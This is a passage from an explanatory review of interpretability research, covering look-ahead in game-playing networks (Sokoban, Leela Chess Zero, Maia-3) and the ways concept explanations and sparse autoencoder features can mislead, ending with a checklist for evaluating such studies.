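The network's weights also suggest how it builds routes. Some weights extend a path by one square in the direction it is already going, and weaker ones let it turn. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along the path and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it. When the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the agent solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

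Taufeeque and colleagues report a result that seems to conflict with Bush and colleagues' table. They tried to change the agent's next action, and succeeded 82.5 per cent of the time with vectors from a probe for box movements but only 20.7 per cent of the time with vectors from a probe for the agent's own movements. The results probably differ because Taufeeque and colleagues tested moves of every kind, and they explain that the channels for the agent's path matter only when it isn't pushing a box. Bush and colleagues steered the agent's path in levels where it had to walk some way before reaching the boxes.

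Plans may also be unusually easy to find in Sokoban. The network's activations have the same layout as the board, and boxes and targets are obvious places to start and end a route. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a different kind of network and preliminary results from a simplified Pac-Man, but say it is unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Future moves in a chess network

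Chess is a harder test because the opponent also moves. The concepts researchers found in AlphaZero mostly describe the current position. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for future moves in Leela Chess Zero, an engine similar to AlphaZero. They switched off its tree search, so any look-ahead had to happen inside the network.

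In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on the square g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4 and gives checkmate. Counting both sides' moves, the rook's is the third. Leela's network keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test whether h4 affects the choice of the first move:

1. Make a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that alters Leela's preferred move but hardly affects a weaker network.
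2. Run Leela on both positions.
3. Run it on the original position again, but replace the activations of one square at one layer with those from the altered position.
4. Measure how far the log odds of the correct first move fall, where log odds = ln(p / (1 − p)) and p is the move's probability.

At layer 10, replacing the activations of the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The most influential other square in each puzzle had an average effect of 0.55. This comparison excluded the square where the first move lands and the one the researchers had altered.

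The network also has a connection that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting this single attention weight, one of about 1.5 million, to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted where the third move would land with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a network with random weights.

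This is good evidence that Leela uses information about future moves, but the intervention is less specific than the one in Sokoban, because replacing a square's activations changes everything the network stores there. Bush and colleagues inserted a particular plan and got the matching behaviour, while Jenner and colleagues mostly removed information and found that the correct move became less likely.

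Their experiments also covered only one line of play per puzzle, so they could not show whether Leela compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested 609 puzzles with alternative lines. Disrupting the squares in one line often made the network choose the other, as expected if it had considered both. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although probes for the seventh were not very accurate. The effects varied greatly by puzzle type. The opponent's moves had no clear direct effect in any type, even though probes could partly decode them.

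### When the right move disappears

Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that Leela solved, so they could not have found cases where looking ahead fails to determine the answer. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) searched for such cases in the same network. They passed the activations from each layer directly to the network's output stage to see which move it would have chosen at that point. In 8,648 puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the correct move first but the final layer did not.

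Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's square again had an unusually large effect, and setting the same attention weight to zero again reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of cases. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on solved puzzles. They conclude that look-ahead works normally in forgotten puzzles and that something else overrides it.

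An early layer can also rank the correct move first for a bad reason. More than three quarters of the forgotten solutions are checks, and a similar share are captures. In an example from Sandmann and colleagues, the early layers favoured captures and later ones favoured checks, even when these moves lost. The network may therefore have solved some of the forgotten puzzles by luck.

A more direct test used puzzles in which look-ahead was detectable and the correct move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. Cutting the single connection removed the correct move from first place in 29.9 per cent of these puzzles. In at least those cases, look-ahead had helped to rank it first.

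The network usually replaced the solution with a quiet move, and 87.3 per cent of the solutions involved a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues therefore suspected that Leela had learned a general preference for safe play. To measure it, they took concepts such as king safety from Stockfish's hand-written formulas and calculated

preference = Σ (probability of move m) × (change in the concept after move m)

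for the move probabilities at each layer. Suppose a quiet move raises king safety by 20 and a sacrifice lowers it by 40. A layer that gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 has a preference of −22. If a later layer reverses the probabilities, its preference is 2. In Leela, the late layers did shift toward protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

The researchers then shifted the activations in a direction that makes the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. They calculated this direction from ordinary positions, not puzzles. The best setting recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Shifting the activations in random directions had much less effect.

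This shows that the direction affects Leela's choices, but it is weaker evidence that a preference for safety had suppressed solutions the network had already found. With the same setting, Leela also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzle solutions tend to be aggressive, so making the network play more aggressively would help with many puzzles, whether or not it had already found the answer.

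Although the last layer discards some brilliant sacrifices, it makes Leela much stronger overall. When the network always played its top-ranked move, the last layer raised its rating from 1,670 to 2,268 Elo points.

Leela was not trained to discard them. Like AlphaZero's network, it learns to imitate a tree search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, the search gave the correct move 93.1 per cent of its visits on average. They suggest that the network learned a sensible heuristic from ordinary games and applied it to rare positions where it doesn't work.

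The two studies of Leela don't conflict. Jenner and colleagues showed that information about future moves affects the probability of the correct move, and Sandmann and colleagues found the same effect in puzzles that Leela gets wrong. The effect isn't always large enough to make that move Leela's top choice. A network can use a concept without taking the action that the concept supports, so someone who reads a winning line from Leela's activations can't be sure that Leela will play it.

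Neither study measured how often this happens in ordinary games. They used puzzles that a weaker network fails, because these are more likely to require looking ahead.

### Does a stronger player look further ahead?

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) tested how the computation in Maia-3 changes with playing strength. Maia-3 is a network that imitates human players and takes an Elo rating as an input, so it can play like a beginner or an expert with the same weights.

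Litman removed each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2,500, and measured how much the score of a chosen move changed. (An attention head is a component that moves information between squares.) The average depth of the computation is

depth = Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect

Suppose a head in layer 2 has an effect of 0.6 and a head in layer 6 has an effect of 0.2. The depth is (2 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.2) / (0.6 + 0.2) = 3. If the second effect grows to 0.6, the depth rises to 4, even though the first head's effect is unchanged.

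Something similar happened in Maia-3. For knight forks of the king and queen, the depth increased by 0.88 layers between the lowest and highest ratings. One head in an early layer had a roughly constant effect, while two heads in later layers became four to eight times as influential. One of the later heads seems to connect squares that are a knight's move apart.

The test is causal, since Litman changed the network and measured the result, but it identifies the layers that matter for a move rather than a plan. The depth also increased for quiet moves and for blunders that the network became less likely to play. If the later layers computed moves further ahead, the shift should be larger for checkmates that take more moves. The shift exceeded that of the best other move in the same position by 0.15 layers for checkmate in one move and by 0.12 for checkmate in three, and the gap between these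 two figures is within the margin of error.

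## When does a concept explanation mislead?

The cyclone network's vector for "eye" may have partly represented satellite images in general, and the skin network's vector for a blue-whitish veil may have partly represented melanoma. These problems can appear in any field because they come from how researchers build and interpret concept explanations.

### The examples can decide the answer

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) kept a model fixed and changed only the images used to explain it. The model sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and the images used to explain it came from two public collections in which people had labelled the objects, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images).

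Their simplest method predicted the model's answer from the objects in each image and listed the objects with the largest weights:

| Scene | Main concepts using ADE20k | Main concepts using Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | Grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | Plaything, road |
| Corn field | Field, plant, sky, streetlight | Tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Legislative chamber | Seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | Microphone, book, paper |

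Both lists describe the same model, but someone who saw only the ADE20k list would think it recognises hockey arenas sensibly, while someone who saw only the Pascal list would suspect a fault.

TCAV had a similar problem. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained vectors for 32 concepts on each collection. The vectors detected their concepts well, with average AUCs of 0.92 and 0.88, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. Unrelated vectors would average about 0. One likely reason for the low similarity is that the collections show different things. Dogs appear in 12.0 per cent of Pascal images and 0.5 per cent of ADE20k images. Vectors this different can still produce similar TCAV scores, but a researcher can't assume that they will.

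Adding examples from the same source doesn't solve this problem. In the pathology search tool, vectors from 20 images closely matched vectors from all the labels, but both sets of images came from the same collection. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend examples that resemble the model's training data, but acknowledge that few suitable collections exist. An easier safeguard is to repeat the analysis with examples from another source and report both results.

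The researchers also found that many concepts were harder to detect than the classes they were supposed to explain. On a scale from 0 to 100, the class "bathroom" scored 43.3, while the concepts "shower" and "bathtub" scored 18.8 and 11.1. A network that finds bathrooms more easily than bathtubs probably doesn't recognise bathrooms by detecting bathtubs first. The comparison slightly favours the classes, because the researchers used a whole network trained to recognise scenes but only a linear model for each concept.

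Long lists of concepts cause trouble for people too. In a study of 125 online workers, some marked which concepts they could see in each picture and then chose which of four scenes the model had predicted. Others saw example images instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Concepts in the picture that people found | Median time per picture | Model's answer predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
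| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| 10 example images per scene | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the concepts people marked pointed to the model's answer. This rate hardly changes between 8 and 32 concepts, so the paper's recommended limit of 32 is based mainly on what participants preferred. 82 per cent chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6 per cent chose 64. Specialists who already know the terms may cope with more, but a list such as the polyp model's 62 phrases should be tested with the people who will read it.

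### Concepts can share a direction

Suppose a layer has two units, the vector for stripes is (1, 0) and the vector for dots is (0.8, 0.6). For every picture, the gradient of the zebra score is (1, 0), so the score depends only on the first unit. The products are

stripes: (1, 0) · (1, 0) = 1

dots: (1, 0) · (0.8, 0.6) = 0.8

Dots get a sensitivity of 0.8 only because their vector points partly in the same direction as the vector for stripes. TCAV counts how often the sensitivity is positive and ignores its size, so both concepts get the highest possible TCAV score, 1. Repeating the test with new random photographs won't reveal the problem if every new vector for dots overlaps with the one for stripes in the same way.

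The 0.8 is a correct calculation, since moving the activations toward "dots" really would raise the zebra score. The mistake is to conclude that the model responds to something that dots have and stripes lack. A researcher can check this by subtracting the shared part from the vector for dots:

(0.8, 0.6) − 0.8 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.6)

The product of the remainder with the gradient is 0, so dots have no effect of their own. Subtracting the shared part from the vector for stripes instead gives

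(1, 0) − 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, −0.48)

and a product of 0.36, so stripes still have an effect.

Subtraction removes only the overlaps that the researcher thought of, and so does training the vector for stripes against pictures of dots. Subtraction also becomes unreliable when two vectors are nearly parallel. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.99, the remainder has a length of only 0.14, and small errors in the original vectors can change its direction completely. Both remedies therefore need to be tested, either on a model whose answer is known in advance, as with the kidney study's artificial data with planted concepts, or on pictures that show one concept without the other.

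Concept bottleneck models face the same difficulty. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) points out that these models usually treat concepts as independent even when they aren't. Some newer designs split the image into separate factors and then match these to concepts, while others arrange the concepts in a hierarchy. The survey rates ten designs on six properties, including resistance to leakage and some structure among the concepts, and none has all six.

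Sparse autoencoders also can't reliably separate concepts that always appear together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that reconstruction alone can't separate them without further assumptions. For instance, if features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) always occur together at a strength of 1, the activations are always (1, 1). The sparsity penalty is lower for one diagonal feature with a strength of about 1.41 than for two features whose strengths total 2, so the autoencoder merges the two concepts.

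### Correlation is not use

Two concepts can also be correlated because something else causes both, which is called confounding. Take a made-up network that sorts portraits into "older" and "younger" and responds only to grey hair. Age makes both grey hair and glasses more common:

| | With glasses | Without glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Older, grey hair | 48 | 32 |
| Older, no grey hair | 12 | 8 |
| Younger, grey hair | 1 | 4 |
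| Younger, no grey hair | 19 | 76 |

The network labels 49 of the 80 people with glasses "older" (61 per cent), compared with 36 of the 120 without (30 per cent). An explanation based on these correlations would attribute the label partly to glasses, but adding glasses to a portrait would never change the label.

The causal framework that Bjøru and colleagues published in December 2025 is designed to avoid this mistake. It has three parts:

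- the model being explained, which turns an input into a prediction
- a generator, which turns concept values and all the other details of a picture into an input
- a causal model of which concepts influence which others, and how

To test a concept, the researcher changes its value, updates any concepts that depend on it, generates the new picture and runs the model on it. One result is the probability of sufficiency. For grey hair, this is

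P(answer would be "older" if grey hair were added | no grey hair, answer is "younger")

In the example, it is 1 for grey hair and 0 for glasses.

The probability for age is harder to determine. Eighty per cent of the older people have grey hair, compared with 5 per cent of the younger people. Of the younger people without grey hair, between 79 and 84 per cent would have it if they were older. The exact figure depends on whether people who go grey young would also be grey when older, which the table can't show. If they all would, the figure is (80 − 5) / 95, or 79 per cent. Bjøru and colleagues allow for such intervals when the causal model is incomplete, and knowledge of the subject can narrow them.

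The framework also assumes that the concepts have no hidden common cause. If a researcher left out age and drew an arrow from glasses to grey hair to explain their correlation, the generator would sometimes add grey hair along with the glasses. The framework would then wrongly report that glasses affect the answer. The generator must also change a concept without accidentally changing anything else.

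Bjøru and colleagues demonstrate the method on classifiers of celebrity faces, and stress that an explanation holds only under the assumptions used to generate it. A medical version would need a causal model of the clinical signs and a generator that can produce realistic images of them, which are both demanding requirements. Changing activations directly, as in the Sokoban experiments, does not require an image generator, but the vectors for correlated concepts may still overlap.

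### Are learned features better than random ones?

Sparse autoencoders don't need concept examples, but it is hard to tell whether they have found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested them on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. Some features were much more common than others, as in real data. Four kinds of autoencoder reproduced 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, mostly the most common ones.

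The fourth kind, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input. It recovered 43 per cent, but 99.9 per cent when all features were equally common. So the failure depends on the method and the data, but good reconstruction doesn't guarantee correct features.

The researchers then compared ordinary autoencoders with partly random ones on activations from language models. In one version, the feature directions stayed random and the autoencoder learned only when to activate them. At one setting, its best single feature detected concepts such as sentiment with an accuracy of 0.70, the same as a fully trained autoencoder's. With tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

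The random directions did worse on other measures. In a test that edited facts, such as which country Paris is in, they scored 0.57 to 0.62, compared with about 0.73 for the trained autoencoder. The version that matched the trained autoencoder most closely overall let the directions move from their random starting points but kept their cosine similarity to those points at 0.8 or more. Language-model judges predicted when its features were active from their descriptions almost as well as they did for the trained autoencoder (0.88 compared with 0.90).

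That version is less random than it sounds, because a feature can change substantially while keeping a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction. For example, a feature that moves from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6) raises its similarity to (0, 1) from 0 to 0.6. By comparison, in the 2,304 dimensions of one of the tested models, even the closest of 73,728 uniformly random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.1 to a given target. The baseline could therefore learn a lot within its limit. The results show that common tests don't reliably distinguish well-learned features from partly random ones. This doesn't mean that trained autoencoders learn nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their findings as a criticism of the tests and not a verdict on the method.

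An average score over all of an autoencoder's features can hide weaker descriptions of the features that contribute most to the total activation, which are also the ones most likely to appear in an explanation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined more than 600 autoencoders. A language model read a description of each feature and ranked three examples by how strongly they would activate it. It got the order right 61.8 per cent of the time for the quarter of features that contributed most, and 64.1 per cent for the rest. The difference is small and did not appear in every autoencoder design. The features that contributed most also had more near-duplicates. Zhang and Wang recommend checking for both problems before using the features.

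### Different features from the same data

Training an autoencoder twice can produce two different explanations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting values between runs. They counted a feature as shared if it had a close enough match in the other run. An autoencoder with 131,000 features, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of its features between runs. A smaller autoencoder trained on a smaller model shared 42 per cent. Even across nine runs on that smaller model, about 35 per cent of a run's features appeared in no other run.

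An unshared feature can still be meaningful. Shared features were easier to describe on average, but some that appeared only once also had accurate descriptions. Older ReLU designs were more stable, and longer training increased the overlap. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives one useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

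In October 2026, Choi, Lim and colleagues proposed a way to make the division more consistent in *Beyond SAEs*. An ordinary encoder estimates feature strengths in a single step, while their method, ConSDL, searches for the best strengths for each input. It then recalculates them without the sparsity penalty, which would correct the strength of 1.95 in the earlier autoencoder example to 2. Finally, it adjusts the feature directions and discourages near-duplicates among features that are active together.

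In 16 artificial settings, ConSDL recovered the known features almost perfectly. On real activations from two image models and two language models, matching directions from different runs had an average similarity of 0.84. This was 17.6 per cent better than the average of six existing methods but only 1.9 per cent better than the best one. For feature strengths, the improvements over the average and the best method were 35.9 and 13.3 per cent.

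ConSDL takes more computing time, and Choi and colleagues tested it only on small models. Consistency also doesn't prove that the features are correct. In the artificial settings, methods with more consistent features tended to recover more of the true ones, but the activations there were built as sparse sums of fixed directions, and real activations may not have that structure. Consistent features can also be redundant. Removing the step that discourages duplicates made ConSDL's directions on one image model more consistent (0.85 compared with 0.78), but 5,564 of its 12,288 features were then duplicates.

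### Finding unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that critics have often judged sparse autoencoders on the wrong task. They accept that simpler methods usually do better when the concept is known in advance. In 113 text-classification tasks, for example, a classifier trained on autoencoder features did not outperform one trained on the original activations. Simply instructing a language model to mention a chosen concept also worked better than strengthening a feature.

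They think autoencoders are more useful when a researcher doesn't know which concept to look for. For example, a researcher might ask what makes people click on a headline and discover that surprise matters. Surprise is a familiar concept, but the researcher didn't know beforehand to look for it.

This is a good defence of using autoencoders to generate hypotheses, but not of treating an unstable list of features as a reliable account of a model. A hypothesis can be useful even if another training run would have missed it. For example, Goodfire's features led the company to fragment length, which it then tested on new patients without the autoencoder.

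### Small changes to the input

An explanation should change when the relevant evidence changes and stay much the same when something irrelevant does. Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptSMILE*, present a way to audit this. Their method alters regions of an image, records how each concept score changes, and fits a simpler model that predicts the changes, giving more weight to images close to the original. It then rates the explanation on five measures:

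- whether it points to the right place
- how well the simpler model matches the concept scores
- whether the regions it marks as important really affect the score
- whether it withstands small disturbances
- whether repeated tests agree

The researchers applied the audit to photographs of the retina, using concepts such as lesions and blood vessels. Concepts from MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images, were located more accurately, and the simpler model captured 85 per cent of the variation in their scores. Concepts from an image-text model were more stable under some kinds of image artefact and did better on the third measure for blood vessels. A single overall rating would have hidden these differences. The audit evaluates the concept scores, so a good result doesn't show that a diagnosis depends on those scores.

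Deliberate changes can be more damaging. Sinha and Zhang describe attacks on bottleneck models that alter an image to remove a concept from the explanation or add a false one, without changing the model's answer. A user who checks only the answer wouldn't notice the attack. These attacks search for the worst possible change, so they don't show how often ordinary noise would have the same effect. The survey also describes defences, such as smoothing the concept values.

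An explanation can also mislead by staying the same when it should change. In another study in the survey, researchers covered the part of an image that showed a concept, and bottleneck models still reported the concept, probably because they had inferred it from the rest of the image. An explanation that never changed would pass every stability test, so an audit also needs to alter the input in ways that should change the explanation.

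### Checks for any study

1. Look for a repeat of the analysis with concept examples from another source.
2. Look for cases that separate the concept from its usual companions, such as melanomas with and without a veil.
3. Compare the result with one from random directions or partly random features, not just with zero.
4. For learned features, check whether they reappear after retraining, or whether a test on new data supports the finding.
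5. Check whether the researchers changed the concept and saw the expected change in the model's output, and whether anything else changed with it.
6. Check that the explanation survives irrelevant changes to the input and responds to relevant ones.
7. Ask how much of the model's behaviour the concepts account for, which completeness scores try to measure.
8. If the study claims to help people, look for a measured improvement in their decisions, including when the AI is wrong.
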